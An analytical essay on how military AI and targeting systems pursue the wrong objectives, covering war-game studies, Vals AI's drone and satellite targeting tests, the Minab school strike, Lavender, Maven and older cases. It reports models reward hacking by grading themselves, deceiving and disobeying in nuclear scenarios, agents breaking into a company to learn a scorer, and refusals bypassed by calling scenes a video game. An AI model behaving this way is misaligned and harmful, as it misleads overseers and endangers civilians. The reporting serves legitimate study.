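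The evaluator found 105 cases of reward hacking, and every model did it on at least three tasks. Those cases would be about 16% of the 646 sessions if all 17 models had attempted all 38 tasks. The true share must be slightly higher, because the rates that Huang and colleagues report for each kind of task would give about 113 cases across all 646 sessions.

Models gamed 30.5% of the open-ended tasks, where they ran a whole piece of research and reported a result, but only 2.9% of the tasks that called for a specific working program. In one open-ended task, every model that took part built its own evaluation and then graded itself. In another task, models trained a text classifier on the answers meant for testing it. The task explained much more of the variation in gaming than the model did.

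Huang and colleagues could also identify when the gaming began in 51 sessions, and the median was 71% of the way through. In 27 of these sessions, the change followed something the model had come across, such as exposed answers or a lax scoring rule. In the other 24, it appeared in the model's own reasoning. Perhaps the models first tried to do the task honestly and gamed the scorer when that went badly. A tester who watched only the first half of a session would usually have missed the gaming.

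None of the 38 tasks was military, and the researchers chose loose scoring rules for the open-ended ones, so the 30.5% figure does not predict how models would behave in a military headquarters. But some staff work has the same structure as these tasks. For example, a model that assesses bomb damage and also writes the report on the strike's success controls both the result and the evidence for it.

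In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

### Fictional countries

In the military experiments it is much harder to tell what score, if any, a model was pursuing. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues in January 2024, was the first of these experiments to attract wide attention. In its conflict simulations, eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, including peace negotiations and a full nuclear attack. Another language model described the consequences after each turn. The researchers tested five models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, all now long out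 of date.

The models started arms races, went to war and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024) quotes one model's reason for a nuclear attack, "We have it! Let's use it." The quote came from GPT-4-Base, the most erratic of the five models, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but had not yet adjusted with human feedback. Text prediction may plausibly explain the worst behaviour in the study, since the quote sounds like a character in a story. The other four models had been trained with feedback to please graders and also escalated, so that training didn't remove the problem.

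The game's design may account for some of the escalation. Every country had to act on every turn, and an agent that chose at random from a list with many hostile options would escalate without any objective. The model that described the consequences could also steer the story towards war.

According to Semafor, the researchers wrote that the models acted far more aggressively than humans tend to in similar situations. No people played any of the countries, so the researchers were relying on what is generally known about human behaviour. *Human vs. Machine*, a later study by Lamparth and colleagues, compared the two directly by giving teams drawn from 214 national-security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and having language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions.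 This is better evidence, and it doesn't support a simple claim that models are more warlike than people. The differences should still concern a commander, who would have to deal with the consequences of individual actions.

*Nuclear Deployed* (2025) tested the conflict between stacked objectives more directly. Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, in scenarios where being helpful to the mission clashed with being harmless and honest. Without being told to, some models took catastrophic actions, such as a nuclear strike, and some deceived others about what they had done. Some also disobeyed instructions and a superior's command. Models with stronger reasoning were often more dangerous.

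The training objectives probably do explain a good part of this result. Training had rewarded the models for completing tasks and for avoiding harm, but nothing guaranteed that they would put avoiding harm first when the two conflicted. The researchers designed the scenarios to create that conflict, so the study shows that such failures are possible but gives little evidence of how often a real staff would encounter one.

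### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. According to Borecraft's *LLMs used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (2026), at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the crises, but there were only three strategic strikes.

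The game offered eight ways to back down, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that no model chose any of them in any game. Models did de-escalate 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, presumably by choosing a less violent action without conceding anything. Payne told Axios that the agents were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

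The gap between 20 games and three strategic strikes suggests that the models did have a threshold, but that it lay above battlefield weapons instead of below them. One possible reason is the game's scoring. Uncrowned Armory's *AI Models Escalate to Nuclear Use in Majority of War Simulations* mentions unnamed critics who think the scoring may have encouraged escalation. The sourcing is thin, but the objection is serious and easy to illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose a game counts only who wins, and a battlefield nuclear weapon raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Using it then always improves the expected score. If the game deducted half a win for any nuclear use, the weapon would have to add more than 50 percentage points to be worth using, and a side that starts at 50% can't gain that much.

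A model that read the first set of rules in its prompt and fired would be following the game's objective. The unused concessions fit this explanation, since surrender is worth nothing when only wins count, but they fit the other explanations about as well. Graders may have preferred answers that sound resolute, and the training text contains many strategists who warn against looking weak. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the scoring to count deaths and by having people play the same game. The 95% figure can't distinguish between them, because all 21 games had the same few players and the same design.

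No model in these studies controlled a real weapon, but the nuclear weapons researcher Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in Semafor, fears that leaders will let AI guide their decisions in a crisis the way drivers follow a navigation app. A model that treats battlefield nuclear use as routine could then do harm just by listing it as an option.

### Marking targets for a drone

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), from Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, describes experiments that came closer to actual targeting. Vals AI researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov published them on 17 November. They tested 14 models, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026). The researchers asked models to mark targets in images or to report whether anyone was visible. They did not ask for decisions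 to strike, because models usually reject such requests.

For the first experiment, the researchers generated nearly 200 drone views of an invented battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, villagers, ambulances and military vehicles, and asked each model to draw boxes around the military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew at least one box, right or wrong, in 79% of its responses, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71%. Some boxes were badly wrong. Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in a single scene, about 14 civilians, and several models marked surrendering soldiers.

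Other models mostly declined until the researchers told them the scene came from a video game. The table combines results from the drone images and from a separate experiment on satellite photographs of Minab, a town in southern Iran where a school stands next to a military compound.

| What the model marked | Asked plainly | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: anything in a drone image | 6% | 92% |
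| Claude Sonnet 5.5: anything in a drone image | 36% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5: the Minab school | 69% | 72% |
| OpenAI's three models: the Minab school | 0% | up to 41% |

The jump from 6% to 92% comes from what GPT-6 Astra learned about when to refuse. It can't come from image recognition, because the model found plenty to mark once the prompt gave it an excuse. OpenAI wants its models to help people who make video games and to turn away people who build weapons. A rule such as "refuse if the violence is real" serves both aims as long as users tell the truth about whether it is. Vals AI's prompt broke the link between what the user says and what is real, much as farmhouses broke the link between dirt tracks and launchers for the search drone. By the definitions used so far, this is closer to goal misgeneralization than to specification gaming, although outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training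 objective to be sure.

Pictures could have the same effect as words. Restyling the images to look like game graphics cut Opus 5.5's refusal rate in one fixed sequence from about 90% to 20%. The finding also casts some doubt on the results of the simulated nuclear crises. If the word "game" changes behaviour this much, a model in a war game may do things it would refuse to do in what looks like a real war. It is just as troubling for an army that an adversary or a careless contractor could make a real war look like a game.

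### "Human below"

In the second experiment, models had the seemingly harmless task of reporting whether a drone image showed a person. If a model answered yes, it received an image of the same place after a bombing, and then an image of the next location. Most models continued the task after seeing the casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra received an aftermath image after 20 of its reports.

Vals AI published some of the models' reasoning. Faced with people lying on the ground, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote that it "must not overthink safety" and had to give its output in the same format as before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that the scene seemed to show casualties and that this was fine, then reported a person below. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect why a model answered as it did, but here it matches the behaviour.

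This result fits the classic problem of a narrow objective better than any other in these tests. The models recognised the people correctly and answered in the required form, which graders and answer-checkers normally reward, but the question did not cover what happened to the people afterwards. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Opus 5.5 stopped after helping to identify four adults and two small children, writing that its answers seemed to be the confirmation step before strikes on people. It also wrote that it was troubled not to have stopped sooner. When the researchers presented the sequence as a game, it continued to the end.

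### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a U.S. strike on the real school killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators' main findings were an analyst's missed note and systems that did not communicate. Vals AI's experiment did not show that any model it tested had a part in the strike.

The researchers used public satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the compound. They asked models to identify military targets with boxes or coordinates, and sometimes limited the request to three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered it or a point fell inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports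 that Opus 5.5 marked it in 22 of 32 ordinary trials and 23 of 32 game trials. These results are the source of the widely repeated figure of about 70%. If the trials were independent, 22 out of 32 is compatible with a long-run rate between about 51% and 82%, so the difference between 22 and 23 is not meaningful.

The rate depends on how often a model marks any target and how often the school is among its marks when it does. NDTV reports that Opus 5.5 marked something in 92% of its satellite responses. If that figure covers the same trials, the model included the school in about three quarters of the responses where it marked anything. OpenAI's models scored zero when asked plainly, but CNews reports that under ordinary conditions they mostly refused or returned empty lists. Detector A likewise never hit a civilian truck because it flagged nothing. When given the game excuse, OpenAI's models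 did mark targets, and at least one of them marked the school in 41% of trials, so their earlier score did not come from recognising the school.

Which model did better therefore depends on whose intent counts. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid the public to use their models for this, so by their standard a model succeeds only if it marks nothing. An army that has chosen to use a model for target analysis wants it to mark the compound and not the school. A model that answered one request in ten and always included the school would mark the school in 10% of trials. A model that answered every request and included the school one time in five would mark it in 20% of trials, but it would be a much better analyst.

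Given the army's purpose, the objective seems a poor explanation of the result. The task was to find military targets, and a mark on a school fails at that task when scored against the true facts, so under the classification used earlier the fault lies in perception, data or learning. A school near barracks looks like another building in a military area when seen from above, and the models had photographs, whereas a real targeting cell should have records of what each building is. The prompt may have contributed, because a model that could find only two convincing targets would have had to put a third mark somewhere if three were requested. The scoring may also have contributed, because a loosely drawn box around the whole compound could cover the school too.

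An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told the press that the evaluation measured Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real military operation. This fairly describes the school experiment but not the second one, in which Claude recognised people correctly and the problem was what it kept doing afterwards.

### Why Claude became more willing

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked a target in 6% of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Vals AI's researchers link the increase in Claude's rate to the constitution Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, which they say lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness.

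If they are right, this would be a rare documented case of a developer changing a model's readiness to help with targeting, probably unintentionally, by editing a written objective. So far, the only evidence is that the change in behavior followed the change in the constitution. Anthropic also changed much else between the two models, and a model that can see more detail in a satellite photograph will mark more in it even if its principles stay the same. The fall in Grok's rate shows that rates can change a lot without any change to Claude's constitution. Anthropic could test the idea by training two otherwise identical models, one on each version of the constitution, but nobody outside the company can.

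### Replies from developers and the Pentagon

No automatic filter blocked any of Vals AI's requests. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. It said the examples clearly broke its rules, that it bans users who do such things, and that it had begun work on further safeguards before the report appeared. It also said that today's most advanced systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, even in authorised settings. Its account of AI and conventional weapons describes real cases of people misusing its models for surveillance and weapons development. OpenAI replied that it prohibits using its public models for violence or unapproved national-security work, suspends accounts that break the rules, and is building protections against misuse with drones.

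The Pentagon does not seem to have answered the report. 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному* says the Pentagon's general position, in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, is that it may use the technology for any lawful military purpose. The article also cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that the Pentagon does not currently put frontier models directly into autonomous weapons.

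Vals AI tested commercial versions of the models, and a military version could be more careful or more obedient. Opinio Juris also objects that a model can do acceptably on a fixed set of questions but behave very differently in a high-pressure workflow where people have to process thousands of its outputs. The test results could be wrong in either direction here too, since an analyst might catch the school, or might approve it at the end of a long shift because the previous two hundred marks were fine.

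Vals AI does not expect anyone to fly a drone with a general-purpose chatbot soon, because the models respond slowly and a drone carries little computing power. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, its researchers see a more immediate risk in using the models to label large amounts of combat video as training data for smaller targeting systems. Those labels would become the y_i in the smaller system's loss function. If a language model had marked ambulances as targets in ten thousand frames, training would penalise the new detector every time it did not mark one, and its accuracy on frames labelled by the same model would look excellent.

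## Records of systems in military use

The researchers in Vals AI's tests chose the pictures and knew which marks were wrong, but outsiders studying a real war usually learn only that people died and that software was involved. That isn't enough to show that an objective was at fault. A case is evidence about objectives only if its record shows what the system, or the organisation using it, scored or optimised, what the commander wanted, what happened, and whether the outcome resulted from the objective or from another cause, such as a wrong entry in a database.

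### The body count in Vietnam

One of the best-documented military cases, the American body count in Vietnam, involves no machine learning. The war had no front line to show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, who commanded U.S. forces there from 1964 to 1968, wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. Headquarters therefore used the number of enemy dead to judge both the progress of the war and the officers fighting it. Many officers commanded a unit for only about six months, so they had little time to earn a promotion through results that took longer to appear.

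In Vietnam, a unit could raise its body count by killing more enemy soldiers, as headquarters intended, but also by inventing deaths or by killing civilians and reporting them as guerrillas, who often wore civilian clothes. Each method raised the count equally. For his book *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed other generals who had held commands in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61% said that units often inflated the body count, and only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress.

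The effects were probably worst in Operation Speedy Express, which the Ninth Infantry Division fought in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. The division reported 10,899 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. The division's defenders explained that many of the dead were killed at night or from the air, when troops couldn't collect weapons, and that many guerrillas carried none. A confidential Army inquiry later estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

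Even an accurate count would have been a poor proxy for winning. The enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by fighting less, while North Vietnam kept finding replacements.

The evidence that the measure itself did harm is strong, because officers described the pressure and the Army's own figures fit their accounts. Fear and permissive rules about when to fire also contributed to the deaths, so nobody can say how many civilians would have died under a different measure. The case doesn't show how often a trained system would behave the same way. But the people who run a targeting system may be working towards a numerical goal of their own, whatever the software optimises.

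### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The software classified targets by rules that engineers had written, so neither shoot-down was a failure of a learned objective. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a U.S. policy group, notes that the behaviour of such systems can in principle be fully specified, and that engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. Even so, a written rule can differ from what its designers would have wanted.

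In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Engineers had written the rule for recognising such missiles to cover types from all over the world, and the inquiry found it much too broad for the threat in Iraq. The commander wanted the battery to defend itself without hitting allies, but the rule was better suited to defending the battery than to protecting allies.

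The inquiry found other causes too. The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers a coded radar signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so its crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. They had trained on generic threats and had about a minute to decide. The broad rule contributed to the mistake, but the crew might have caught it if any one of these other problems had been absent.

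In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes a different kind of mistake in the F/A-18 case. The Patriot battery's equipment showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The software had no way to represent the difference between preparing to fire and firing.

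A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, all successfully, in a campaign of about 41,000 allied flights, or about 4,600 for every missile. In that campaign, a rule that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The task force noted that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, so the balance between the risk of missing a missile and the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft should have changed.

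### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army has used at least two systems that help produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender, by most accounts, rates people. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes both as data-processing systems that use satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage to support high-precision targeting.

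The most detailed account of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. They said that Lavender had learned the features of known militants and then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be one. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90% of the marks correct, after which the army let officers rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

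If the sample was typical, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The true number could be higher, because the accuracy check depended on what the army counted as a militant. One source told Abraham that the team had used "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil-defence workers in the training data. A model trained on those labels would score better by marking other people who communicate and move like rescue workers.

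The number of marked people also depended on the score at which the army treated someone as a militant. The model supplied the scores, and officers chose the threshold. Abraham's sources said that their superiors pressed them for more targets, and that on some days they lowered the threshold. By the reasoning used for the two vehicle detectors, lowering it means giving less weight to wrongly marking a civilian relative to missing a militant.

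The sources also said that, early in the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant. If that is true, many of the civilian deaths fell within limits that commanders had set and are not evidence that the system departed from the commanders' intent. Someone who thinks the limits were criminal is objecting to the intended goal, which a better proxy would have served more efficiently.

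The Israeli army denies using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and says that analysts must examine each target independently. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Lavender among deployed AI systems for command and targeting, but it relies on public reports and can't settle the disagreement. To settle it, an outsider would need the model, its training labels and the thresholds used on particular days.

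The Gospel is a clearer case of people counting the wrong thing, although the evidence is thin. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza in a year and that the machine had produced 100 in a day. An anonymous intelligence source told Abraham for an earlier article that staff felt judged by how many targets they generated. A target count has the same weakness as the body count, because a worthless target adds as much to it as a valuable one. But the source gave only one person's impression of the staff's incentives, and nothing public shows that the Gospel itself was trained to maximise the number of targets.

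### Maven and the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The current Maven Smart System, from Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence and presents the results to planners. According to The New York Times (2026), Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that U.S. forces used Anthropic's tools in the opening attack on Iran, within hours after the president announced that the government would stop using them.

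That attack hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours listing proposed targets and checking that each fitted the operation's aims. Maven helped condense much of that work into minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads U.S. Central Command, said that people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

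Nobody has published what Maven optimises, and it probably has no single objective. Its image detectors presumably minimise a loss on labelled pictures, while Claude, which it also uses, is a language model trained in several stages. How the system ranks possible targets isn't public. The commanders had orders to mount an overwhelming air assault. A thousand targets in a day is impressive for that purpose, but the figure doesn't show how many were worth hitting. The parallel with Vietnam would be close if the command had rewarded its planners for the number of targets, but no published evidence shows that it did.

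Americans for Responsible Innovation considers Maven the clearest example of automated recognition improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors. It also argues that the speed and volume that make such systems valuable weaken human oversight. Both claims can be true, because a system can identify objects correctly more often while leaving people less time to catch the errors that remain.

### What is known about AI and the Minab strike

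People often cite the strike on the school in Minab as a failure of military AI. The Pentagon hasn't released its inquiry, so most of what is public comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN, and from outlets that repeat their reports.

In February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Iran and its grounds. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards compound, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes how the targeting record became wrong. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years without correcting the database.

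Several people could have caught the error. The Pentagon had cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site. The order for a massive opening attack left less time for checks. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

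CNN's sources give a different account. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites them as saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling staff to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". The software did its job if it warned staff and they carried on, but staff misunderstood what it could do if they trusted it to warn them and it didn't. Both could have happened if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if they reported only a record's age and not whether it conflicted with newer evidence. The published accounts don't establish whether staff misunderstood the software, bypassed its warnings, or both.

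| Question | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Did an AI system independently decide to attack the school? | No published evidence of this |
| Did Maven malfunction? | No published evidence of this |
| Did Maven or Claude propose the site or raise its priority? | Unknown |
| Did a person verify the target before approving it? | Lawmakers have asked; no official answer |
| What score, if any, did the site receive? | Unknown |

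The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explicitly links the strike to AI. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but that doesn't show that they were.

On the evidence so far, the strike on the school resulted from a data error that several human errors allowed through. Given the true facts, a strike on a school would score badly on any objective the United States could plausibly have had. The outdated database entry is enough to explain why the site looked like a valid target. An objective may also have contributed indirectly, though this is a guess. If Central Command praised planners for having many targets ready by a deadline, a check that removed a target would have made them look worse.

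After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people had missed. This suggests that the earlier version lacked this function or had a weaker one. The staff who relied on that version apparently believed it had an aim that nobody had built into it.

Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, holds the command responsible. The Decoder reports his view that there is no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism. A rough estimate supports his first point. If checking a site against recent images takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites takes 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. A large command could do that in the weeks before a war if it still had enough people who knew how.

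A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House said the UN body behind the mission had achieved nothing for human rights. In its conclusion, the mission judged the attack as a whole and did not assign any blame to software.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

A language model played a much more direct part in another episode of the same war. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report in the spring had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays the details from CNN's four sources. An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence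 on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined classified and public information and drew a false conclusion, and the analyst didn't notice the error. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the source of the intelligence on the manifest, had issued a statement. It was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own.

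The analyst presumably wanted to know what was on the ship, but the chatbot had been trained to predict text and please graders. Both objectives can favour a definite answer over "the manifest doesn't show this", as in the earlier example of the blurred launcher, so they could plausibly have caused the error. But a mistranslated cargo term or a false source in the classified files could have led a careful human to the same conclusion. Investigators could test this by giving the same model the same question and documents a hundred times. If it reported nuclear parts only occasionally, it would probably be inventing them. If it did so every time, they should look for a misleading document by removing the suspect ones in turn to see when the answer changes.

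The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the format of a standard intelligence report, which may have done as much damage as the false conclusion. Commanders can't check every report themselves, so they rely partly on the format, which used to be evidence that a trained person had worked through the material. Software can now produce the format without that work. This is the causal version of Goodhart's law, and it could happen here without anyone intending it.

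CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standards for catching them. The people who caught this one had time to reread the report, but the planners of a thousand strikes in a day may not have had time to do the same.

### Drones that choose targets in Ukraine

In June 2026 New Scientist reported that drones with no human oversight had killed soldiers for the first time, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026) quotes the report at length. In a test two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had sent 10 small drones towards the front, where each covered three to five kilometres in about 10 minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them.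 "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. He also said that Ukraine never adopted the method more widely.

The evidence for the deaths is indirect, because the drones sent back no video. HuffPost Greece relays that a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar carried out the test and that Kokhanovskyy didn't supervise it himself. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of soldiers and a truck, and the unit concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them. If one drone hit each target, about seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing, or hit something the unit didn't want to hit.

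It seems fairly clear that the commander intended to attack only enemy fighters. The commander chose an area that should have held only enemy forces and released weapons that would attack whatever they recognised there. Protecting everyone else therefore depended mostly on the choice of area. The rule would match the intent as long as only enemy fighters were inside, but not if the area also held a medic, a man trying to surrender or a lost Ukrainian patrol. There is no report that this happened, but without video the unit had no reliable way to find out.

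What the model was trained to recognise remains unknown. The Slovenian report *v Ukrajini so odprli Pandorino skrinjico, ki se je vsi bojijo* (2026) notes that the Ukrainians didn't explain how the drones selected targets. It adds that the drones weren't Aero Center's own, although New Scientist says Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology. Ukrainian officials said they forbid using AI in the final stage of an attack. InternetUA, relaying Ars Technica, points out that nobody has compared the drones' choices with those of human pilots.

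*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, describes a second case, in which a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The drone contained an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator, so Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself.

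The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but much weaker evidence that the drone selected its own targets. A chip and cameras can also guide a drone to coordinates that a person selected before launch. If the drone did select its targets, its model may have mistaken the civilians for soldiers, or its designers may have programmed it to attack any moving vehicle. The people who launched it may also have been content to hit civilians. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson were crimes against humanity, so one can't assume that the intended goal excluded them. The case therefore shows only that autonomous guidance may already be killing civilians.

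### The case for machines that recognise better

People also often kill the wrong people. In December 2024, according to Task & Purpose, the U.S. cruiser Gettysburg mistook two American jets returning from strikes in Yemen for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The cruiser's crew had much the same problem as the Patriot crew in 2003, despite many upgrades in the two decades between.

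Mishra and colleagues argue that advances in machine learning could reduce misidentification and the harm it does to civilians. They describe systems that look for civilians passing through an area, or for protective symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an attack when they detect either. The objective of these systems counts detecting a civilian as a success, unlike that of a detector trained only to find launchers.

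The best-known figure behind this argument comes from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a research organisation that works for the U.S. Navy. Lewis helped lead the U.S. military's Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010, and has attributed about half of the civilian-casualty incidents he examined in Afghanistan to misidentification, meaning that forces mistook civilians for fighters. In most of the others, civilians were near a correctly identified target. The figure rests on military records, many of them still classified, so outsiders can't repeat the count. Half of the incidents also may not account for half of the deaths. Even so, misidentification probably isn't rare, because inquiries into individual strikes have often found it.

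It is unclear how much civilian harm better recognition would prevent. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The drone crew had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours. They correctly saw a man loading containers into a car, but wrongly decided that the containers held explosives rather than water. A perfect detector of cars, men and containers would have identified the same objects without correcting that mistake. However, an Air Force review found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though easy to miss. Software built only to detect children might have stopped the strike.

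Civilian harm also depends on how many strikes an army carries out once its targeting improves. Suppose that a certain number of strikes causes 100 incidents of civilian harm, 50 of them through misidentification, and that new software prevents 30 of those 50. The same number of strikes now causes 70 incidents. If the software also lets the army carry out 50% more strikes of the same kind, the total rises to 105. Any increase in strikes above about 43% would cause more incidents than before. Faster target production in Gaza and Iran makes this a serious possibility, although an army might also use better software to win with fewer strikes.

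People made the fatal mistakes at Minab in February, but that alone doesn't show that a machine would have made fewer. Software that compared the database entry with a recent picture could have detected a football pitch where the record showed a military site, and Palantir's new tool seems designed for this kind of check. Yet several commercial models in Vals AI's tests marked the same school as a target when given the picture.

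### Why outsiders can rarely prove an objective failure

The Pentagon's handling of the Minab school strike illustrates the first obstacle. A U.S. official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, but more than 120 days later the Pentagon had published no final account. In October, senior officials intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, which would not in itself make it public. Even a published report might not mention an objective function, since its reported findings are about databases, staffing and haste.

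Training details are even harder to obtain. To show that an objective caused a death, an investigator would need the loss or reward function, the labels, the threshold in use that day, a log of the system's inputs and outputs, and accurate information about who was at the site. The army may hold the logs, a contractor the code, and a third company the language model inside the system. Each has legal or commercial reasons to keep its part private, and each can say that the others are responsible. Palantir, for example, has said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data, which may be accurate but leaves the Pentagon to answer questions about that data.

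Full access to a trained model would help investigators less than it did with Patriot. British investigators could read the rule that classified the Tornado and judge it too broad. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that users can't easily interpret or audit the decisions of a trained model, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of parameters that nobody wrote. Only the model's owner can retrain it with the suspected term of the objective changed, and an owner facing lawsuits has little reason to try.

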